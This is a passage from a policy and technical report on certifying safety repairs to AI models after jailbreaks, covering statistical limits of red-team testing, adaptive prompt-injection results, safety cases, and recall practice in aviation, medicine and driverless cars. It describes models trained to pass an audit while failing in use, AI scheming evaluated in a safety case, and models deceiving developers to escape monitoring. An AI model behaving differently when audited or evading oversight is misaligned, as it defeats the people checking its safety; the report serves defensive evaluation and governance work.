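Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and outputs wx for an input x. Currently w is 2, and the output at x = 2 must stay within 0.4 of 4. So 2w must lie between 3.6 and 4.4, and the allowed region runs from w = 1.8 to w = 2.2. If a training step would move w to 2.5, projection sets it to 2.2 instead, the nearest value in the region. The output at x = 2 is then 4.4, the highest allowed.

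Now suppose the developer wanted a w of 2.5 to fix a flaw at x = 3, where the output was 6 and should have been 7.5. After projection the output there is 6.6, so most of the error remains. The guarantee covers only what the model already did well. Adding the repair to the requirement doesn't help, because the region has to contain the current parameters, and the current model fails the new requirement. Once a repaired model passes the developer's tests, the developer could compute a region around that model so that later updates don't undo the repair.

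Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that when a system must stay available, applying an update known to be safe is better than taking the model offline. That is reasonable if the developer also has good evidence that the update removes the vulnerability.

A real model has too many parameters to find the largest safe region exactly, so the method looks for a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. It carries these limits through the network layer by layer to find the worst output that any point in the box could produce. This takes up to four times as much computation as running the model normally. An algorithm then adjusts the box to make it as large as possible without breaking the requirement.

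Even this proof has a statistical part, because the developer can measure φ only on a sample of examples. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the worst average score measured in the box must be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and a β of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an error rate below 10%, the developer would have to measure a worst case of 6.1% or less. With 10,000 examples the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. The examples also have to be independent draws from the inputs that the model will meet in use.

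The experiments were small. In one, a network with two convolutional layers learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. Its accuracy was competitive with that of existing methods for preventing a model from forgetting old tasks, most of which don't guarantee a minimum accuracy as this one did. In another, the researchers took numerical summaries of text from large language models, trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech, and then updated that layer on five other data sets. The updated classifiers kept useful guarantees on the original task, though they were sometimes slightly less accurate on the new one. The guarantees covered only the added layer, since the language models never changed.

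A safe region can also leave little room to learn. In one test with digits, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with an ordinary region. It rose to 73% when the researchers used a small sample of that task to decide which parameters most needed room to change. A developer fixing a jailbreak has examples of it and could use them in a similar way. Scale is a harder problem, because the calculated limits become looser in deeper and wider networks. In a deep enough network, the early layers may be almost frozen.

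### What a clean set of tests shows

For most properties of a large model, the developer has to rely on tests. If the repaired model fails on a share p of attacks, the chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests with no failures, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tests.

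*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 harmful prompts, so a clean result supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the model's failure rate. But a model that fails once in a thousand attempts would still pass all 520 tests more often than not.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes them all |
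|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

A low failure rate per attempt may not be enough against someone who keeps trying. If safeguards block 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the developer would need to test about 5,800 attempts and see the safeguards block every one.

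Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who sends the same blocked prompt 100 times may get blocked 100 times, so 63% would be too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed much more often than independent attempts would, and once somebody publishes a prompt that works, others can succeed on their first try. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change based on how the defence responds. On a small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. A developer that tested only fixed attacks would have underestimated the success rate by about half.

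Skilled testers also adapt, so their prompts are not independent tests. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. By the same reasoning, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage classifier system presumably amount to far fewer independent trials.

One expert campaign can still be strong evidence if it would probably have broken an unsafe system and probably not a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and acceptably safe ones 10% of the time. If it doesn't break the system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Suppose the developer starts from even odds and thinks that releasing a failed repair would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It needs to cut the odds by a factor of at least 100, which takes three such campaigns that all fail to break the system,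 each by a different team with no shared notes. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptably safe systems, one unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

To find out how good a testing campaign is, a team needs to try it on a system known to be unsafe. A developer that has just repaired a model can use the version it withdrew. If the team can't break the old version, its failure to break the new one is very weak evidence that the update is safe.

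Similar prompts add less information than different ones. Suppose 300 test prompts come from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.1. Under Kaur's correction, the 300 prompts give only as much information as about 88 independent ones. The bound also applies only to the kinds of input in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two attack benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to about 9,000 real user queries. Real attacks may be closer to the benchmarks, but nobody has published a large collection of them to check this against.

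Small samples give wide bounds on the chance that a model answers safely. *Lumos* (2025) reports tests of two small models with 50 random jailbreaks for each of ten prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the certified lower and upper bounds averaged 39% and 90%.

Testing agents is harder, because an agent may keep its progress after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. An agent has failed all ten tests of each step, and its developer wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. The test results justify that confidence for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed. An update that improves an agent's memory could therefore invalidate an old test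 result without making the agent better at any individual step.

### Assuming that the model is unsafe

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that declares a model safe only if the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that it is unsafe. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable success rate for a particular attack, and ζ, the highest acceptable chance of wrongly declaring the model safe.

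An attacker can usually run an attack with different settings, such as the number of steps it takes. For each setting, the developer runs the attack on examples the model did not see in training and calculates a p-value, which is the chance of seeing that few successes or fewer if the true success rate were α. The model passes only if the largest p-value is no higher than ζ, so the result depends on the setting that works best for the attacker.

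Suppose α and ζ are both 5%, and the developer tries three settings on 100 examples each. The attack succeeds zero, one and two times, which gives p-values of 0.6%, 3.7% and 11.8%. The model fails because 11.8% is above 5%, even though the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time in any setting. If the attack still succeeded 2% of the time in the worst setting over 400 examples, the model would pass. A developer that tests too little will therefore rarely get a certificate by luck.

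Trying every setting could take too long, so Feng and colleagues use an optimisation method to search for the worst one. They tested image classifiers against attacks that make small changes to a picture and found that larger models were generally harder to fool. The guarantee covers one named attack, up to a fixed limit on how much it can change the picture. They point out that no test could control the risk without such a limit.

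Text has no obvious equivalent, because an attacker can rewrite an entire prompt. A developer could instead limit the number of attempts or the hours an attacker spends. The same logic would apply, but the certificate would not cover attackers with more time.

### What outside testers and a safety case add

A statistical test can't show whether the developer measured the right thing. Outside testers can try attacks that the developer didn't think of, check that they are testing the system users will get, and question the assumptions behind a statistical bound. They also have less reason than the developer does to want the update to pass.

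In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. They found that the argument didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading losses each came from a single faulty change that got past ordinary controls without any stealth. More tests of the model's stealth would not have revealed this problem with the premise.

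The review took about four months of one person's full-time work, over three calendar months. A developer with a model out of service can't wait that long. It could ask outsiders to review its general argument before anything goes wrong, and then to check only what an update changes. The reviewers would need good access to the system, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise calls for auditors to have deep, secure and timely access.

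DeepMind's argument was a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. They note that AI safety cases often rely on showing that a system is no worse than an existing one. The previous version is a sensible comparison for a routine update, but not after a withdrawal, because being no worse than a model with a known vulnerability doesn't show that the new version is safe.

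Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a case for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer has to argue, among other things, that:

- The harmful requests in its tests represent what real attackers would ask for.
- The safeguards in the tests are no stronger than those in service.
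- The testers are more skilled than novice attackers, have comparable resources and have good reason to try hard.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.
- If the risk starts rising towards the agreed limit, the developer will correct it within a month.

An update can undermine any of these claims. If the developer trains a classifier on the testers' prompts, for instance, the classifier may learn to block those testers without getting better at blocking anyone else. In the example, the developer learns from the testers' attacks only through the routine it also uses to patch the live system.

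Clymer and colleagues measure whether testers can get past the safeguards and how long it takes them. Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers, which would take ten days to collect from an unprotected model. Getting past the safeguards adds 30 days. If half of would-be attackers would spend ten days on the project but only one in twenty would spend 40 days, the safeguards deter 90% of those who would otherwise have finished. Clymer and colleagues then estimate the remaining harm and subtract the harm that people would cause without the model's help. They acknowledge that the results depend heavily on experts' guesses about how attackers behave.

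Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check that it was short enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, but the risk took three months to exceed the agreed level because the attackers' projects were slow. For harm that takes only a few days, such as some cyberattacks, a month would be much too long.

A safety case also loses its value if nobody updates it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites an older complaint in safety engineering about "shelf-ware", safety cases that sit on a shelf, and stresses that the evaluation of safety-critical systems continues after release.

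### Objections to certification

Much research on certified defences concerns small changes to a model's input. A certificate of this kind guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same if an attacker changes the input by less than a calculated amount. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the certificate doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every input. An attacker may also have altered the input already, in which case the certificate protects the wrong answer.

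They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look, and that most cover only a narrow range of attacks. For example, a guarantee against small changes to an image's pixels probably won't cover rotating the image. If a company trusts the certificate and drops its other protections, the result may be "more security theater than actual security".

The objection about wrong answers is weaker against the proof for model updates, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues score the model's answers against known correct ones. The objection about narrow coverage still applies, because their guarantee covers only the chosen task.

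Some researchers have responded by making their assumptions more realistic. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses to the altered versions. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success rates fall gradually instead, and replaced the assumption with a minimum probability that the attack fails. The new guarantee is weaker but more believable, although future attacks may respond differently to character changes.

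A dishonest developer can also cheat an audit. Cryptographic certification lets a company prove that its model passed an audit without revealing the model or its training data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that a company could manipulate the training data so that the model behaved well only during the audit. They obtained a certificate for more than 99% accuracy on the audit data, but the model got less than 30% on new examples of the same kind.

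Luck and colleagues also give an audit template and prove that it meets a stricter definition of security. Its lesson for ordinary testers is that they should choose their prompts after the developer has finished the update, keep them secret, and use new ones next time.

NIST, the US standards agency, raises a broader objection. In June 2026 the agency's news release on the subject announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It works roughly as follows:

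1. There are infinitely many prompts that a policy should block, because an attacker can always make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that prints the prompt is longer than n.
3. Suppose a checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
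4. If n is large, this search program is much shorter than n, because it only has to store the number n and some fixed instructions. It would therefore be a short program that prints a prompt which no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

A second theorem extends the argument to prompts of limited length. In both theorems, the statement that the checker can't verify concerns the length of programs rather than whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. A filter that refused every prompt would withstand every attack, though it would be useless. The theorems therefore don't seem to establish NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get through. The better evidence for that conclusion is that testers keep finding jailbreaks in systems that survived earlier testing.

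Even if NIST is right, its proof rules out only a certificate of complete protection. A developer could still show that a particular attack technique fails more than 99% of the time. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find prompts that work, and that adding new rules can stop old attacks. NIST recommends constant testing, frequent updates and quick recovery to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

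### What an honest certificate would state

A certificate for a repair should make a claim narrow enough for someone else to check. It should state:

- The exact model version, system prompt, classifiers and tools that the testers examined.
- The technique that the update is meant to stop, with the number of independent tests, the number of failures and the resulting limit. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure would support a limit of 0.1% for attacks of that kind, with 95% confidence.
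- How many expert teams attacked the system, how much time and access they had, and whether they could break the old version.
- How the update affected earlier fixes and harmless requests, including ones that resemble the attack, as in PatchBench.
- Who did the testing, who paid for it, and whether the developer could withhold the results.
- Which attacks and uses the tests left out.

Developers rarely publish even the number of failures and the number of tests behind a harm rate. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both.

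The certificate also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a statistical certificate for models that screen prompts, and warns that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the screening model can invalidate the guarantee. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also want developers to explain how long a case remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. New tools or a longer memory should end a certificate too, because they can make the same model more dangerous.

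How long a certificate should last depends on how quickly attackers find new techniques and how quickly they can do harm with them. A certificate might reasonably last a month for a safeguard against slow weapons projects, but perhaps only a few days for one against cyberattacks. When a certificate expires, the developer should repeat the tests but shouldn't automatically withdraw the model, because expiry doesn't make it more dangerous. If the new tests aren't finished in time, the developer could restrict the riskiest uses until they are.

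## How medicine, aviation and road safety certify updates

Medical devices, aircraft and driverless cars can kill people when they fail, and patients can also die because they lack a device they need. Regulators in all three fields have legal procedures, set up before anything goes wrong, for deciding which repairs a manufacturer can make while its product stays in use and which require taking the product out of use.

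### Changes agreed in advance for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer normally needs a new review for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeated reviews are awkward for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain every few months. Congress addressed this problem in December 2022 by authorizing predetermined change control plans. If the FDA approves a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without another review.

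In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

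Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays from one brand of scanner. Its plan might allow it to release a version retrained for a second brand, provided that version finds at least 92% of cases in 1,000 new images from five hospitals and does no worse on the original scanner. Software that looked for lung cancer instead would need a new review, because the plan doesn't mention cancer.

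Manufacturers therefore need no new review for changes too small to have required one anyway, which they only have to document, or for larger changes that follow an approved plan. The December 2024 version of the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), allowed plans to cover software that updates itself as well as changes made by people. In a draft for all kinds of device, the FDA asked for plans to include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as the law firm King & Spalding reports.

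The 2024 version also advised that test data should be independent of the training data, should generally come from different hospitals or other sites, and should represent the patients and places the device is meant for. The manufacturer sets the pass mark before making the change, so it can't choose one afterwards that the new version happens to meet.

Another rule keeps small declines from adding up across versions. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version since changed under the plan. AI developers could likewise compare each update with a fixed, reviewed version. If a developer compared each update only with the previous version, and allowed it to refuse up to half a percentage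 point more of harmless requests, ten updates could all pass and together raise the refusal rate by five points.

A change control plan can't cover a repair that nobody foresaw, but some repairs to AI models are predictable. Developers know that people will find new jailbreaks and that safety classifiers will have to be retrained. A developer could agree in advance on how it will retrain a classifier, which tests the new version must pass and how many extra false positives are acceptable. The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for changes planned in advance. Such a plan would suit a classifier better than the model it protects, since a classifier has one narrow job that testers can check.

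### A rollback for the Airbus A320

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. In Europe, operators may fly an aircraft covered by a directive only as the directive allows, unless the authorities agree to an exemption. Because the duty falls on the operator, it doesn't depend on the manufacturer controlling the aircraft.

On November 28, 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive for the Airbus A320 family after an A320 pitched nose-down without a command. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency directive, Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in L104, one version of a flight-control computer, as a possible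 contributing factor. In the worst case, the fault could move the elevators, the hinged surfaces that tilt the nose up or down, so far that the aircraft exceeded its structural limits.

The directive required airlines to install a version called L103+, by replacing or modifying each affected computer, before the aircraft's next flight after November 29. It also banned them from reinstalling L104. ch-aviation, an aviation news service, reported that the directive covered around 6,000 aircraft. On newer aircraft the repair was a software update that essentially reversed a recent one and took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed new hardware.

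The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the European requirements the same day. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), it estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered might need the work, at three hours and $255 of labour each. The estimate excludes the cost of parts, for which the FAA had no figures, and of any cancelled flights. The agency skipped the usual public consultation because of the danger and invited comments afterwards. EASA consulted on a revised directive in April 2026 and issued it in July. The revision clarified definitions and allowed the use of other suitable computers.

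Both agencies acted on a suspicion that the computer caused the incident, without waiting for proof. They could do this because the repair was quick and airlines could go back to a version that regulators had already accepted. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was similar because the company had the previous version ready.

The directive also allowed an aircraft to make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site. AI regulators could make a similar exception for people helping with a repair. The order against Fable 5 had no such exception, so it shut out the UK's AI Security Institute.

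### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. A false high reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with a switch, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released it.

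On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. Nine days later, the FAA ordered pilots to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, also shortly after takeoff. The FAA grounded the type on March 13, once evidence suggested a link between the crashes, and kept it grounded for 20 months, until November 18, 2020.

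The November 2018 order resembles a restriction on an AI model, because it left the fault in place and relied on people to contain it. The FAA (2020) wrote in its final review that neither crew had been able to manage the stabiliser's movements and the other cockpit effects of one failed sensor. It therefore set a stricter requirement for the repaired aircraft, under which safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

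Boeing's early work dealt mainly with when MCAS switched on and reset. After more testing, the FAA examined how MCAS worked within the larger system that adjusts the stabiliser. A safety analysis by Boeing and the FAA also found another computer failure that was extremely unlikely but dangerous and would have required a timely response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the faulty commands caused by such a failure.

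The finished repair covered seven safety issues. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft. Boeing also revised emergency procedures, pilot training and a warning that had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service.

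The review took more than 60,000 hours of FAA staff time. The FAA did about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's tests. It also had a board review the changes, and the board's technical experts had not worked on the original certification.

The A320 repair was so much faster mainly because Airbus had an earlier version to go back to. MCAS was part of the 737 MAX's approved design, so Boeing had to design a new version and prove it safe. The two crashes had also cast doubt on the original certification, which made it harder for regulators to rely on earlier approvals.

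A vulnerable AI model can resemble either aircraft. A rollback may be enough if a recent update caused the flaw, but it cannot remove a flaw that every earlier version shares, which leaves the developer with a problem closer to Boeing's.

### Remote recalls of Tesla and Waymo cars

In the US, a car safety recall can be a software update sent remotely. Tesla announced one on December 12, 2023, for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant driver supervision. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

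The update enlarged a warning on some models. It also made the car check the driver's attention more strictly just after Autopilot was switched on, and near traffic lights and stop signs off highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Owners could also choose a new setting that made it more obvious when they had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

The update spread quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars (90%) as remedied in its first reporting period, early 2024. By the end of 2025 the share had reached 98.8%, leaving about 23,700 cars unremedied.

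In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update worked, after finding 20 crashes of cars that already had it. The number of crashes depends on how far the cars had driven, so it doesn't show by itself that the update failed. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update.

In preliminary tests with the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting meant to reduce confusion about the steering was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. These overlapping changes make it harder to tell which, if any, made the cars safer.

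A mechanical fault is easier to check. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could become heavy or fail, and repaired them with a remote update aimed at voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards. According to Quartz (2026), NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, citing the recall. The Autopilot recall had to change how people behave, and misuse of an AI model presents the same difficulty.

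Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had an even better chance of a clean repair because it owned every affected car. It described the fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An August 2025 software release had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. This was a regression, since the feature for keeping out of the way of buses had not caused the problem earlier.

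Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company tested a correction and installed it on all 3,067 cars in stages between November 5 and 17, then filed the recall in December. It reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Waymo finished the repair less than two months after the first known incident and kept the taxis running in the meantime.

In November 2026, however, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This may mean later changes worked, though police don't see every violation.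 NHTSA has yet to determine whether the later incidents had the same cause.

### The suspension of Cruise's permits

California took the driverless cars of Cruise, another taxi company, off the road. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

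The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met with Cruise the next day. According to the California DMV (2023), the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service.

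The DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise's driverless tests. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and the missing information had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department also cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information.

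Cruise could presumably have updated its fleet as easily as Waymo did, but the department didn't know how far the problem extended and had reason to doubt the company's account of it. A safety update is hard to certify on evidence from a company that has just left out the most important part when describing an accident. This is a good reason for AI developers to let outsiders test a repair, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

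Like CISA's order on Ivanti products, this one was specific. It described the accident, named the rules involved, and required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies before resuming driverless testing. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The company could still test cars with a safety driver on board, which left it a way to work on the problem.

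### When an update can replace withdrawal

In these cases, a certified update could safely replace withdrawal only if four conditions held:

- Someone knew where the fault was.
- The repair had a written requirement to meet.
- The tests represented real use.
- The repair could reach every unit.

The A320 case shows that a regulator may not need a full explanation of a fault if it knows which part to remove. A foundation model usually has no single faulty part, so its developer may put a classifier around it instead. The comparison with aircraft then fails because people who use jailbreaks will try to get past the new classifier, whereas a broken sensor does not adapt to Boeing's new software. The developer therefore has to keep testing after the original technique stops working.

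Requirements are easier to write for products with a defined purpose than for a foundation model as a whole, which has no complete specification to test against. A Waymo car must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights, and the FDA can judge a device by what its manufacturer intends it to do. A foundation model's developer can still write a requirement for a particular repair, such as blocking 99% of attacks that use one technique while refusing no more than 1% of similar harmless requests, and a hospital can write one for the product it builds on the model.

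Testing may be the hardest condition to meet. Waymo knew the fault, had a clear rule to follow and updated every car, yet NHTSA still doubts that the repair was adequate. Foundation models have more varied uses than taxis, so their tests are even more likely to miss something. NHTSA's practice of checking a repair after its release is worth copying. Outside testers could return a month after a model is updated, try attacks that have appeared since, and compare the results with what the developer promised.

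Developers of hosted models can reach every deployed copy almost at once, while Tesla still had thousands of cars to reach after two years. Copies of open-weight models are much harder to reach than cars or aircraft. The FAA could send its A320 order to all known US owners, who were then legally required to comply, but nobody has a comparable list of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

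## What the law requires of AI developers

A mix of European, US federal and US state laws governs what a developer must do about a vulnerable model. Their rules cover reporting incidents, correcting faults, withdrawing products, keeping safeguards working and keeping essential services running. Several of the strictest rules don't apply yet.

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July and postponed many of its rules. The act treats general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, separately from the AI systems that companies build on them. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. An AI system is "high-risk" if it serves a sensitive purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan,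 or is a safety component of certain regulated products.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply such systems | From December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses, and August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
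| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software | Reporting since September 11, 2026, most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Since January 17, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | From January 1, 2027 |
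| US export controls | Anyone who exports controlled technology | In force |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Voluntary |

### Reporting an incident

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The article gives no deadline in days.

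The act defines an incident as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that a researcher finds but nobody uses is therefore not a serious incident, however dangerous it is. The Fable 5 bypass would probably not have been reportable under this rule.

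A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the deadlines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the companies that signed it. A signatory sends its first report within a set time after learning that its model was involved in an incident:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters.
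- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Its reports should cover the chain of events, the root cause, the company's response, and any near misses its monitoring has detected.

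A company that signs the code isn't legally presumed to comply with the act. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", though a company may rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

The Commission has also published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should ease the fear of lawsuits that may discourage companies from recording jailbreaks, although someone could still sue over the incident itself.

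Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, which the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. They normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty will have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then.

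Article 73 also affects repairs, because the supplier must inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could hide the cause of an incident. A developer can do this fairly easily by saving a copy of the faulty version and sending a short notice before changing the system.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow and covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by the theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

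SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals used a jailbroken model to write an exploit and then ran the attack themselves, the developer might have nothing to report under SB 53.

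New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53.

The federal order of June 2 sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws and distribute patches, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The order creates no duty to report jailbreaks. Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The second promise includes jailbreaks that nobody has yet used to cause harm, which EU and California incident rules mostly do not cover, but it binds only Anthropic.

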